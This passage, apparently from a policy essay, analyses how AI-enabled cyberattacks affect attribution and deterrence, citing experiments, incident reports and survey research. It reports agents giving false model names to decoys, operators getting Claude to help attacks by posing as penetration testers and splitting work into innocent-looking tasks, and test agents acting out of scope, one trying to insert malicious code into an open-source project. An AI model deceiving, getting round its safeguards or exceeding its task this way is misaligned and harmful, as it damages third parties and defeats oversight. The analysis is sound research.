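In the enterprise runs, most of the model's actions appeared in the public profile of the group it was imitating: 80 percent for APT29, 71 percent for APT28, 64 percent for APT41, 60 percent for Sandworm and 55 percent for Lazarus. Balassone and colleagues conclude that people could plausibly mistake these attacks for the real groups' work, and that the habits in the catalogue no longer identify the attacker.

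The match looks much weaker when measured by the share of a group's profile that the model reproduced. Across all the runs, the model used only 4 to 34 percent of the profiled techniques that could have worked on these networks. It never got in through a phishing email, wrote its own malware, encrypted its communications or covered its tracks. The lack of custom malware matters because such malware is often among the most distinctive things a group leaves behind.

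In all 20 runs the model also began by scanning the network, looking for services and guessing passwords. The five personas started to differ only in the later stages of an attack, which the model reached only on the enterprise network. A defender that stops intruders at the edge of its network therefore sees the behaviour that is least useful for identifying them, so good denial can leave a government with less evidence for punishment.

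*Synthetic APTs* makes two separate claims, that AI lets anyone pose as a particular group and that AI makes all attackers look alike. An attacker who wants to frame Russia needs the first to be true, because the second would only make the attacker anonymous. The evidence is better for the second, and the paper says that the model's traces "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles". The study compares each run only with the group the model was told to imitate, but supporting the first claim would also require comparing it with the other four groups. If the APT29 runs also matched 75 percent of the Lazarus profile, their 80 percent match with APT29 would be little evidence that the model had imitated APT29.

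It also didn't ask any analyst to name the attacker. A real investigator would have looked at who rented the servers, what hours the hackers worked and what intelligence agencies had intercepted. An AI copying a catalogue page would not reproduce that kind of evidence, and a human using the AI could still make mistakes like the Moscow searches or QTFY's email address.

There are other reasons to treat the study with some caution. The same AI model drew up the lists of techniques from the logs, although a person checked them. All the main runs used one attacking model and one set of agent software, though a preliminary test with different software reproduced the distinctive habits of two of the five groups. The researchers declare no competing interests, but Alias Robotics makes both the agent software and one of the defending models, and the company that supplied the networks employs another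 author.

Even so, imperfect imitation can do harm. Suppose an investigator starts with a 20 percent chance that a certain Russian group carried out an attack. A pattern of behaviour appears in 60 percent of that group's attacks and in 5 percent of everyone else's. By Bayes' rule, finding the pattern raises the chance to 75 percent. If AI impostors make the pattern appear in 30 percent of other attacks, finding it raises the chance only to 33 percent. The real group is then much less likely to face retaliation, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

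### Identifying the AI instead of its owner

If attackers who use the same AI behave alike, a defender may at least be able to recognise the AI. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services to do this. Each decoy looks like an ordinary company system guarding something valuable, such as access keys. To get the keys, an attacking agent has to answer questions that a real company might ask.

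One decoy prompts connecting agents to name the AI model they run on. The agents gave the true name at some point in 89 percent of runs, but they also gave false names in 32 percent. One agent running on Grok 4.6 tried 69 differently written names in 123 attempts. Most of the false names were placeholders or models that companies had already retired, so the researchers could discard these and take the first remaining name, which was correct in 89 percent of runs.

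The decoy also prompts for a short text, such as a log entry explaining why someone needs the keys. Models differ in their wording and the details they include, and a simple program can compare the text with samples from known models. Using both kinds of evidence, Pasquini and colleagues picked the right model out of 15 candidates in 90 to 92 percent of runs on two of the decoys. They could also identify the software that runs the model, known as its harness, from behavior such as how long it waits for a slow reply. This worked in 92 percent of runs, though with only four candidates. When they told six models to lie about their names, the names became unreliable, but the writing still helped identify the models.

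Identifying the model used in an attack does not identify the attacker, since millions of people may use the same model. If a company runs the model on its own servers, it may have records of the customer responsible, and investigators who have identified the model know which company to ask. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, there may be nobody to ask. The technique could therefore help most against attackers who use commercial AI, which gives those who most want to stay anonymous a good reason to avoid commercial AI.

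Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an AI agent recognised publicly available decoys 97 percent of the time when its instructions described what to look for, and 19 percent of the time otherwise. They published the code for their own decoys, which helps other defenders but also lets attackers practise.

A restricted defender can use these decoys because they stay on its own network and only record what comes to them. Other designs lure the attacking agent into running the defender's code on the attacker's machine. That could reveal far more about who is behind an attack, but Pasquini and colleagues regard it as a form of hacking back, which a restricted AI's rules would probably forbid. The restriction leaves the defender with less evidence, but it also protects third parties whose machines the attacker has hijacked.

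### AI as the investigator

AI can obviously help a human analyst to search millions of log entries. Whether it can judge who was responsible is less clear.

Early results depended heavily on specialised training. *CyLens* (2025) reports that a small model trained for attribution identified the right attacker in 84 percent of test cases, compared with 40 percent for the general-purpose model GPT-4o. Another system, *AURA* (2025), uses several AI agents that combine their reasoning with a library of threat intelligence. Such systems are probably most vulnerable to an impostor who has read the same published profiles. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) sensibly treats recognising false flags as a separate task from matching techniques to a group, because a model could be very good at matching and still be misled by planted evidence.

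*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested how well three models from 2024 extracted basic facts from 350 reports on known hacking groups. Without extra training, the models correctly named the group a report was about 87 to 89 percent of the time. Given a group's name and description, they identified its country of origin 70 to 78 percent of the time. Balassone and colleagues cite the study as showing that language models attribute attacks inconsistently and with too much confidence, but the tasks it tested are easier than attributing an attack.

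The evidence of inconsistency is slight. Mezzi and colleagues repeated each question ten times, and the resulting score ranges were at most 0.06 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The evidence of poor calibration is stronger, though it comes only from GPT-4o. On average, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 19 percentage points when it named a group's country, and by 45 points when it named the type of group, such as a criminal gang or a state's hackers. The other two models almost never got the type right, scoring 2 percent. Overlapping categories may partly explain these results, since "nation-state actor" and "spy" were separate answers.

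These models are long out of date, but calibration will matter for any model that advises a government. Suppose a government retaliates only when it is at least 75 percent sure who attacked. An AI that overstated its confidence by 19 points would report 90 percent when the true figure was 71, and the government would retaliate even though its threshold had not been met. An AI that was right less often but reported its confidence accurately could be a safer adviser.

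A more recent test, *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), used raw evidence instead of finished reports. It reconstructed 56 attacks from published accounts and turned them into 370 cases, with 16.4 million log records in total. The cases differed in how much evidence the victim had collected and kept. Eleven language models investigated them, starting from unverified leads. On average, the models found enough evidence for 44.3 percent of the attackers' actions that the logs could establish, but the records they cited in their reports supported only 25 percent.

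That test covered only what the attackers did, which is the first part of attribution. The difference between the two figures still matters for deterrence, because a government that wants allies to join its sanctions has to show them its evidence. An AI that found the proof but left it out of its report would be of limited help. But fixing the citations may be easier than finding the missing evidence, and a human colleague could do some of that work.

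### When the public wants to hit back

Better investigation mainly raises *a*, the chance of attribution. Researchers have studied *w*, the willingness to retaliate, by describing an imaginary attack to people and asking how their government should respond. They change one detail at a time, such as who carried out the attack, and compare the answers. Elected leaders find it easier to act with the public's support, although the public doesn't decide whether to retaliate.

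Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, asked 2,025 Americans to choose between pairs of cases that differed in several ways at once. For example, a pair might include an attack that investigators were 70 percent certain came from China and one that they were 40 percent certain came from Britain. Support for economic, diplomatic and military retaliation was lower when investigators were less certain who was responsible. This fits the formal models, in which a defender holds back when it might punish the wrong country.

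The effect of doubt also depended on the suspect. Respondents gave allies the benefit of the doubt more often than rivals, and their answers varied with their political party. Greater suspicion of rivals is partly reasonable, since a rival is more likely to have attacked. But an investigator who reports 70 percent certainty may already have allowed for that, in which case the public would be counting the same suspicion twice. This would make false flags more effective when they implicate an unpopular country. It would also give that country less reason to refrain from attacking, because it could expect blame whether or not it attacked.

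Slow attribution also seems to reduce support for retaliation. Hedgecock and Sukin's *Responding to Uncertainty* (2023) reports a survey experiment that varied the type of attack, the damage, how certain the government was about the culprit and when it found out. Certainty and timing together had the largest effect on support. Covert physical attacks also drew less support, so the caution isn't limited to cyberattacks. On this evidence, the seven and a half months Washington took to blame Russia for NotPetya may have reduced support for retaliation, even though the attribution was correct. An AI defender that shortened an investigation would raise both *w* and *a*, without needing any power to strike back.

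Researchers disagree about whether the damage an attack does affects support for retaliation. Hedgecock and Sukin found strong support regardless of an attack's scale. But Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans generally favoured a response in kind and became willing to go further as deaths and economic losses rose. Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, surveyed 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel and found strong support for retaliation only when cyber terrorism had killed someone. Blagden's argument that resolve grows with the severity of an attack therefore has some support, mostly for attacks that kill, but it is harder to judge whether it holds for catastrophic sabotage without deaths.

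Leal and Musgrave also varied the attacker, and their respondents wanted harsher retaliation against state agencies and terrorist groups than against individuals or civilian hackers. A lone hacker is already hard to find and has little to lose, and he may also face a public that is less eager to punish him. Governments therefore have a reason to disguise their soldiers as freelance hackers. If AI lets individuals do as much damage as states, however, the public might treat them more like terrorists, because its anger also rises with the death toll.

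### Deniable attacks and milder responses

A state can benefit from denying an attack even if no one believes the denial. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, point out that governments can be certain who attacked them and still face a denial, as when Iran denied involvement in the 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities despite video evidence. They tested how such deniable attacks affect the desire to retaliate among cadets at the US Military Academy, who know more about military affairs than most of the public and may one day advise on whether to retaliate. Some cadets read about attacks carried out through computer networks or by proxies, while others read about attacks that a state could less easily deny.

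The cadets were more likely to favour escalating, meaning responding more severely than the attack itself, after a deniable attack than after an undeniable one. But the responses they chose after deniable attacks were milder overall. Sukin and Hedgecock explain this with an escalation ladder. Deniable attacks tend to be on the lower rungs, where escalating is relatively safe. Near the top, people hesitate to escalate because the next step might be a major war, but any response there is severe.

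In the earlier inequality, a deniable attack can both raise *w* and lower *C*. Suppose an open attack brings a 40 percent chance of retaliation that would do the attacker 100 units of harm, and a deniable one brings a 60 percent chance of retaliation that would do 40. The expected penalty falls from 40 to 24, even though retaliation is more likely. With different numbers, the penalty could rise. An experiment that measures only how many people want to retaliate therefore can't show which kind of attack a government deters better.

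Proxies may protect their sponsors less than the sponsors hope. Sukin and Hedgecock cite Scott Williamson, who found that people blamed a sponsoring state less when it acted through a proxy but supported forceful retaliation just as much. They also cite Jonathan Wilkenfeld and colleagues, who found that crises involving proxies were more likely to escalate, even when the proxy's first move was non-violent. If the victim retaliates only against the proxy, the sponsor loses very little and can repeat the attack, so the victim has a reason to retaliate against the sponsor.

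### Crisis games and real decisions

Survey respondents face no consequences for choosing to retaliate. In a crisis game, players take the roles of a country's leaders, argue over their options and have to consider what the other side will do next. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran such a game with 580 players for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023). Some teams learned that an enemy might be able to disrupt their nuclear command network, and some learned that they could disrupt the enemy's.

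Players who trusted their own cyber weapons too much launched more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces. This was a greater danger than fear of disruption, which did not make the teams rush to use nuclear weapons. Teams with a vulnerable network were also more inclined to automate the decision to launch or to hand it to junior commanders. The game was mainly about whether retaliation would still be possible, so it offers less evidence about doubt over who attacked. But it does suggest that protecting the command network reduces the temptation to automate, and a restricted AI could do this without any freedom to attack.

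A game can't reproduce the fear of a real war, so a leader facing an angry public and a nuclear-armed rival may be more cautious than a player. The mild American responses to the Sony and NotPetya attacks suggest this. Sukin and Hedgecock also cite research by Yehonatan Abramson and Gil Baram, who found that governments often respond to cyberattacks by trying to save face and reduce tensions, even when they are highly confident they know who was responsible.

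The surveys are therefore poor evidence of how often a government would retaliate. They are probably better evidence of what would make retaliation more or less likely, because the groups faced the same artificial situation except for the detail the researchers changed. Even for that purpose, the surveys simplify attribution, since a respondent who reads that investigators are 70 percent certain can take the number as given. A president would hear different estimates from different agencies, perhaps including one from an AI whose confidence nobody knew how to interpret, while the accused government denied involvement.

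## AI-enabled attacks since 2025 and the evidence of who was behind them

Published reports of real AI-enabled attacks almost never say how certain investigators are as a percentage, whereas a survey experiment can tell participants that investigators are 70 percent certain. Some reports name a culprit without giving reasons. Most of the reports come from private companies, and the company that knows most about an attack is sometimes the one whose model the attackers used.

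### Spies, criminals and students on the same service

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, detected a spying campaign run on its own service. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

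Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the campaign. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. The operators got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms testing clients' defences and by splitting the campaign into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its findings.

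Anthropic expressed no doubt about who was responsible, but it published no evidence linking the group to the Chinese state. It described circumstantial signs, such as the choice of targets and an apparent handover of access to other teams for longer-term spying. These suggest an intelligence service but don't show which country's. MITRE, which runs the ATT&CK catalogue, calls the same group a "likely China nexus espionage actor", which is more cautious and leaves open whether the government sponsored it. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold its evidence, since other attackers could learn from it what to avoid.

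Over the following ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, warned victims and worked with the authorities. It described no arrests or sanctions. Losing some accounts is a very small penalty for a state intelligence service, so *C* in the earlier inequality was close to zero even though *a* was apparently high.

Criminals worked in much the same way, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The company suspects several of them were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and reached systems holding tens of millions of an airline's passenger records. One of them broke into a software company and stole data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same attacker collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate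 networks in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

In this case Anthropic published more of its evidence. A French-speaking operator who called himself frkoo, among other names, exposed the address of one of his servers and the credentials for several Telegram bots. He also sold stolen payment cards through a website with an address that imitated the French national police's. Leads like these could help police find a person, but they are less useful for proving that the scattered operators belonged to one collective, which Anthropic inferred from their similar approaches and objectives. Similar methods are weaker evidence than they used to be, because attackers who use the same model may behave alike, as the *Synthetic APTs* experiment suggested. Anthropic banned the accounts and contacted government authorities, but again announced no arrests.

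Anthropic concludes that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it, and that states and criminals now differ mainly in what they want. A ransom demand is a useful clue to the attacker's motive, but it usually comes after the theft and can be fake, as NotPetya's was.

A group in the Chinese city of Changsha is harder to classify. It targeted about 50 organisations, studied foreign government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, and had AI agents search security products for unknown flaws around the clock. The agents also gathered the kind of public military documents that Chinese intelligence would want. Yet two of the operators were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. When the operators broke into networks by hand, they concentrated on victims inside China. Anthropic calls the operation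 espionage but doesn't claim that the government ordered it. The students may have been working for the state, hoping to work for it, or building a portfolio.

### The intrusion in Taiwan

In early July 2026, AI agents spent four days attacking government systems in Taiwan. The Israeli security company Dream described the operation on 12 August without naming the country, and Taiwan's digital ministry then confirmed that agents had broken into government agencies. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attackers ran up to eight agents, mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and stole more than 2,500 personnel records. They then moved on to the nuclear safety agency. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that they also targeted at least seven energy companies. The ministry reported no disruption.

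Dream had unusually rich evidence because it recovered the attackers' whole workspace, an archive of about 1,400 files, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. The files showed that the attackers had built their system from two open-source agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw, but not which AI model the programs ran on. The attackers had labelled their work an authorised penetration test, much as GTG-1002 did with Claude, so the model presumably had some safeguards to get around.

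Language was the best clue to the attackers' origin. TechRadar reports that the documentation contained Simplified Chinese, which is used in mainland China, while the stolen data was in Traditional Chinese, which is common in Taiwan. According to OODA Loop, Dream considered this strong evidence of how the operators wrote but didn't attribute the attack to any group. Taiwan's ministry didn't name a source either. Outside experts suspect an operator based in China.

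They are probably right, since few others have as much interest in Taiwan's officials and its nuclear safety agency. But the evidence is weaker than it may seem, because anyone can tell an AI to write its notes in Simplified Chinese, and China is an obvious country to imitate. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day against government networks in 2024. In Baliga and colleagues' model, when one suspect attacks this often, others are less likely to be blamed for their own attacks. The evidence also doesn't show whether the attacker was a Chinese intelligence officer, a contractor or a patriotic student, which a government would need to know when deciding whether to retaliate.

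Nobody has announced any penalty for the intrusion. With no named culprit, there was nobody to penalise.

Later that month, according to Lee, the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled the volume of their attacks after handing reconnaissance and malware development to DeepSeek and other open-source models. The models wrote code to exploit flaws and collected about a thousand internet addresses. TeamT5's chief analyst said DeepSeek was fairly powerful and had "very low cyber guardrails". The finding concerns groups in general, so it doesn't show who ordered any particular attack. Lee mentions no consequences for the groups.

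### The developer as a witness

A company that hosts an AI model can see the attacker's instructions, including their language and timing, and what the attacker asked for before the attack began. The victim sees incoming traffic, which may arrive through hijacked routers in a neutral country. The host can also look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that the most dangerous users stood out more for how they organised the AI's work than for their technical skill. In the Changsha case, the company also learned about an operator's internship and job interviews, which no victim could have found in its network logs.

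Besides giving evidence, the host may be able to monitor, restrict or stop an agent directly, as Baldoni (2026) points out in *Fighting AI with AI*. In older attacks, private companies typically controlled the network under attack but not the attacker.

If attackers run an open-weight model on machines they control, no developer sees how they use it. If they rent the machines, the cloud company may know who rented them, but it usually wouldn't see their instructions to the model. This setup also has no equivalent of the fixed domains that let American authorities disable QTFY's tools.

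Kang Lee, a researcher at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Chinese AI makes attacks harder to trace and stop, including when Chinese companies host the models themselves. Those companies may have useful records, but they don't report criminal use of their products as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Records they won't share are of little use to investigators in Taipei or Washington.

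Invented numbers can illustrate how much losing a cooperative host could matter. Suppose attackers make a revealing mistake in 40 percent of campaigns, and a cooperative host can independently identify them half the time. The chance of attribution is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70 percent. Without the host, it falls to 40 percent. If an attacker would gain 10 and expects retaliation, once identified, to cost 20 on average, losing the host cuts the expected penalty from 14 to 8. That makes the attack worthwhile even though willingness to punish it hasn't changed.

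Even a cooperative host may see too little of an attack to identify the attacker. Kathir (2026), in *Chinese-Speaking Hackers Use Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek AI Agents*, describes a campaign against government systems that combined Claude, an American model, with two Chinese ones. Anthropic would have seen only the part that ran on Claude.

Attackers can also hide behind somebody else's account. A lone French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties, media outlets and think tanks using only stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use an AI model. He mixed his requests with those of the keys' real owners and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. At first glance, the host's records in such cases point to an innocent customer. An attacker who wanted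 to start a quarrel could steal a military contractor's key, which would make a convincing false flag.

How persuasive a company's evidence is depends on how much people trust the company. Anthropic has commercial reasons to show that it catches misuse, and outsiders can't inspect its logs. Its own account was enough to justify banning GTG-1002, but a government that wanted allies to join in sanctions would probably have to show them more evidence.

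### What investigators can find without a host

A case from November 2026 is a good test of Lee's argument, because the attackers mainly used DeepSeek's models. In Antoniuk (2026), *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments*, the Singaporean security company CloudSEK describes a server that the hacking group Silent Lynx had left exposed. It held more than a dozen gigabytes of stolen documents, hacking tools and records of an AI agent's work. The agent helped with reconnaissance and data collection and erased traces from the computers it had entered.

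Silent Lynx was inside the computer network of Tajikistan's railway from at least mid-August to early October. It used one railway employee's credentials to get into the system that ministries use for official letters, and built tools to download thousands of documents that had passed through the defence ministry.

CloudSEK concluded with medium confidence that the group had ties to Kazakhstan. The operator gave the agent instructions in Russian, and somebody had made test connections through a home internet provider in Kazakhstan. Earlier research had pointed to the same country. None of this established a link to the Kazakh government. CloudSEK's attribution without a host was about as good as Dream's with 1,400 files, and its evidence was somewhat better than the public evidence in Anthropic's case against GTG-1002.

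VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes another operator who was just as careless. He ran 66 AI-driven operations in 16 days and reached 48 systems before the contents of his server leaked onto the internet. TeamT5 also connected attacks to state-affiliated groups, even though those groups used open-source models.

AI agents may even create more of this evidence. To work for days, they need written notes on their targets, stolen passwords and next steps, much of which a human hacker could remember. Claude kept such notes for GTG-1002, which made it easy for one operator to take over from another. An investigator who found such notes could easily reconstruct the campaign.

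However, these cases are a biased sample, because researchers write about the servers they find and nobody can count the operators who secured theirs. AI could also help attackers to be more careful. According to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking operator who spied on Ukrainian and European officials had agents check whether security products could detect his malware and rewrite it until it was no longer detected. Malware that changes this often is harder to match with a group's earlier work. Anthropic still considered its findings consistent with public reports linking the operator to Midnight Blizzard, another name for APT29, but it had an advantage because it hosted the AI he used.

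| Campaign | Model | Confidence about the culprit | Main evidence made public | Reported penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Claude | Firm: a Chinese state-sponsored group | None for the link to the state | Account bans |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Claude | Suspected | Aliases, exposed server, similar methods | Account bans |
| Changsha group, 2026 | Claude | Firm about two students, silent about the state | Studies, internship, job interviews | Account bans |
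| Taiwan, July 2026 | Unknown | No official attribution | Simplified Chinese in the files | None |
| Silent Lynx, 2026 | Mainly DeepSeek | Medium: ties to Kazakhstan | Russian instructions, home internet connection | None |

The firmest claim about a state has the least public evidence, and no attacker in the table suffered a penalty likely to deter a government. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, found a similar pattern in 11 operations, including Stuxnet and other attacks that predate current AI models. Technical attribution was comparatively strong, but legal consequences and compensation were nearly absent. They chose operations already attributed to a state, which partly explains the strong attribution but not the lack of consequences.

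Lee's argument therefore holds better for stopping attacks than for identifying attackers. Without a host, nobody can warn the victims while the attacker is still planning, or switch off the agent partway through the attack. Investigators may still identify the attacker later if he makes a mistake. This makes denial more important. A restricted AI defender that explores a stranger's exposed server might break a rule against entering other people's systems, even if the server is unprotected. The rules should specify whether the AI may do this or must leave it to a human.

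### More suspects

In September 2026, Google's threat intelligence team warned that AI was giving attackers with fewer resources the reach of a nation state (Townsend, 2026, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*). The team found that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were increasingly using AI to automate their attacks and run more of them.

Recent cases fit that description. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes someone who did this for money with a team of AI agents. In November, the security company Acronis reported on a single operator whose 12 agents had targeted organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services (*BOSSAI*). Ten years ago, an investigator who saw that many simultaneous intrusions would have suspected a large organisation.

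The strongest evidence about cost comes from a test by the British government's AI Security Institute. It built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

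At $168 per attempt, an attack can be worth trying even if it will almost certainly fail. One criminal group in Anthropic's report sought at least $1.5 million for data stolen from a single victim. If a successful attack earns that much, an attempt is profitable on average if its chance of success is better than about 1 in 9,000. This leaves out the attacker's time, servers and fear of arrest, but even a tenfold increase in cost would raise the required chance only to about 1 in 900.

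The test was easier for the models in some ways. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions, so the result doesn't mean that any customer could do the same. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless responded that organisations should reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

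These safeguards also affect attribution. For now, an autonomous attack as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra's would point to someone who had a leading model without its safeguards or had found a way past them. That list is fairly short, and the developer could probably check it against its records. It will grow when open-weight models catch up. The AI Security Institute found that they had trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that they cost much less to run and that users can easily bypass their safeguards. If the same delay applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, an open-weight equivalent would arrive in the first half of 2027. The institute warns, though, that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will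 match the jumps that closed models have made since early 2026.

A hypothetical example shows how a longer list of suspects makes attribution harder. Suppose a country can expect five sophisticated intrusions a decade, four by a rival state and one by anyone else with the skill. Before looking at any other evidence, investigators can be 80 percent confident that the rival carried out a given intrusion. Now suppose cheap AI gives the same ability to 200 small groups, each with a one-in-ten chance of using it once in the decade. They add 20 expected intrusions, bringing the total to 25, and the chance that the rival carried out any given one falls to 16 percent.

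To get back to 80 percent, investigators would need evidence 21 times as likely to appear if the rival was guilty as if someone else was. Intercepted orders might be that strong, but notes in the rival's language almost certainly aren't. Motive could help if the attackers stole something like the blueprints of a submarine, which most of the 200 groups would have no use for. It would help very little with an attack that any of them might want to make, such as shutting down a hospital and demanding money.

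The rival can benefit from this without doing anything. It also has a reason to welcome open-weight models that small groups can use, even if it never helps one of those groups.

### Attacks nobody ordered

Several incidents in 2026 showed that an intrusion can happen without anyone choosing to attack. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each published an account of tests in which their AI agents had affected systems outside the test. OpenAI's case involved Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Anthropic's came from evaluations of hacking ability, and Meta's involved a misconfiguration in testing by another organisation. Baldoni cites all three as early warnings of what autonomous agents can do.

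The AI Security Institute had a similar incident. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute reviewed 122 test runs with seven models and found 19 out-of-scope cases. In the most serious one, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled their filters against cyber misuse, but they hadn't asked for the malicious code. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* identifies the model behind that agent as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It also reports that in later simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

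The volunteers who maintained that project could easily have mistaken the code for an enemy's work, because spies and criminals also plant malicious code in open-source software to reach everyone who uses it. If investigators had traced the attempt to a British government institute, they would have identified the right organisation but could still have misunderstood why it happened.

Baldoni argues that investigators now have to determine whether someone ordered an AI's harmful behaviour, the AI acted unexpectedly on its own, or a malfunction or hijacking caused it. This adds another step at which a case can fail. Suppose a government retaliates only when it is at least 75 percent sure that a rival attacked deliberately. It is 80 percent sure that an AI agent came from the rival's military, and thinks that if it did, there is a 75 percent chance that someone ordered the attack. That makes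 it only 60 percent sure of a deliberate attack, so it does not retaliate.

Accidents also weaken deterrence because a state that attacked on purpose could hide among them. A threat can't stop an attack that nobody decided to make, so in Baliga and colleagues' model accidents would work like attacks by a group that can't be deterred. The state could even admit that the AI agent was its own and call the attack a malfunction, as a government might blame a rogue official.

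That excuse carries less weight in international law than one might expect. Nayak and colleagues explain that a state is responsible for what its own organs do, whether a human or a machine carries out the act. A state is therefore responsible for an agent that belongs to its military cyber command, even if no officer chose the target. If the agent belongs to a private company, the state is generally responsible only if it directed or effectively controlled the operation, which is hard to prove. A threat to hold states responsible for their own agents' accidents could give them a reason to test and supervise those agents carefully, but it would also raise *b*, the chance of punishment for a state that had attacked nobody on purpose.

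OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the institute all came forward, and they could know what their agents had done. A government whose secret cyber unit made the same mistake might prefer to say nothing. If it did explain, it would need a complete record of the agent's instructions and actions to convince anyone, and it might not want to show that record to the country its agent had broken into.

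## Policies that deter states and deny means to small groups

When investigators can't tell who ordered an attack, governments may apply the wrong rule if their policy treats states and small groups differently. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, explicitly relies on this distinction. It proposes restraining rival states by threatening to sabotage their most dangerous AI projects. It also recommends that governments deny terrorists advanced chips, the weights (parameters) of powerful models, and dangerous capabilities.

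### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a threat of sabotage between states that they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If only one state had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, it might design weapons that overwhelmed its rivals and even defeated their nuclear forces. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence, with covert cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres. If every government expects this, each should hesitate to try for dominance.

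Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* why states are vulnerable to this threat. Leading AI projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile, and security at most AI companies is lax. So a state that is building superintelligence has a project that other states can find and threaten.

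A terrorist group has no comparable project to sabotage, and some groups don't fear losses. But training a leading model costs far more than a small group can pay, so the group has to use models built by others. Governments may be able to block its access to those models.

MAIM is closer to deterrence by denial than to deterrence by punishment, because the racing state mainly risks losing its project. Let *V* be the value of getting superintelligence first, *k* the cost of the project and *s* the chance that rivals successfully sabotage it. Racing stops being worthwhile when

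(1 − *s*) × *V* < *k*

If *V* is 1,000 and *k* is 50, *s* has to exceed 95 percent. A state that has already spent the money saves nothing by stopping, so even 95 percent isn't enough to make it stop. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND made essentially this objection, writing that a state is about as badly off if it halts a project as if a rival sabotages it, since it loses the project either way. David Abecassis raised a similar point in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. He also doubted that sabotage could reliably stop progress.

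Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. They want states to reserve their most serious threats for the riskiest methods, above all "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. A rival might then choose slower, safer methods, and it would have to spend heavily on protection. In the example, if protection raised *k* from 50 to 200, the necessary chance of sabotage would fall to 80 percent. But protection is meant to make sabotage less likely to succeed, so the rival might still be better off.

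### Whether a saboteur can stay anonymous

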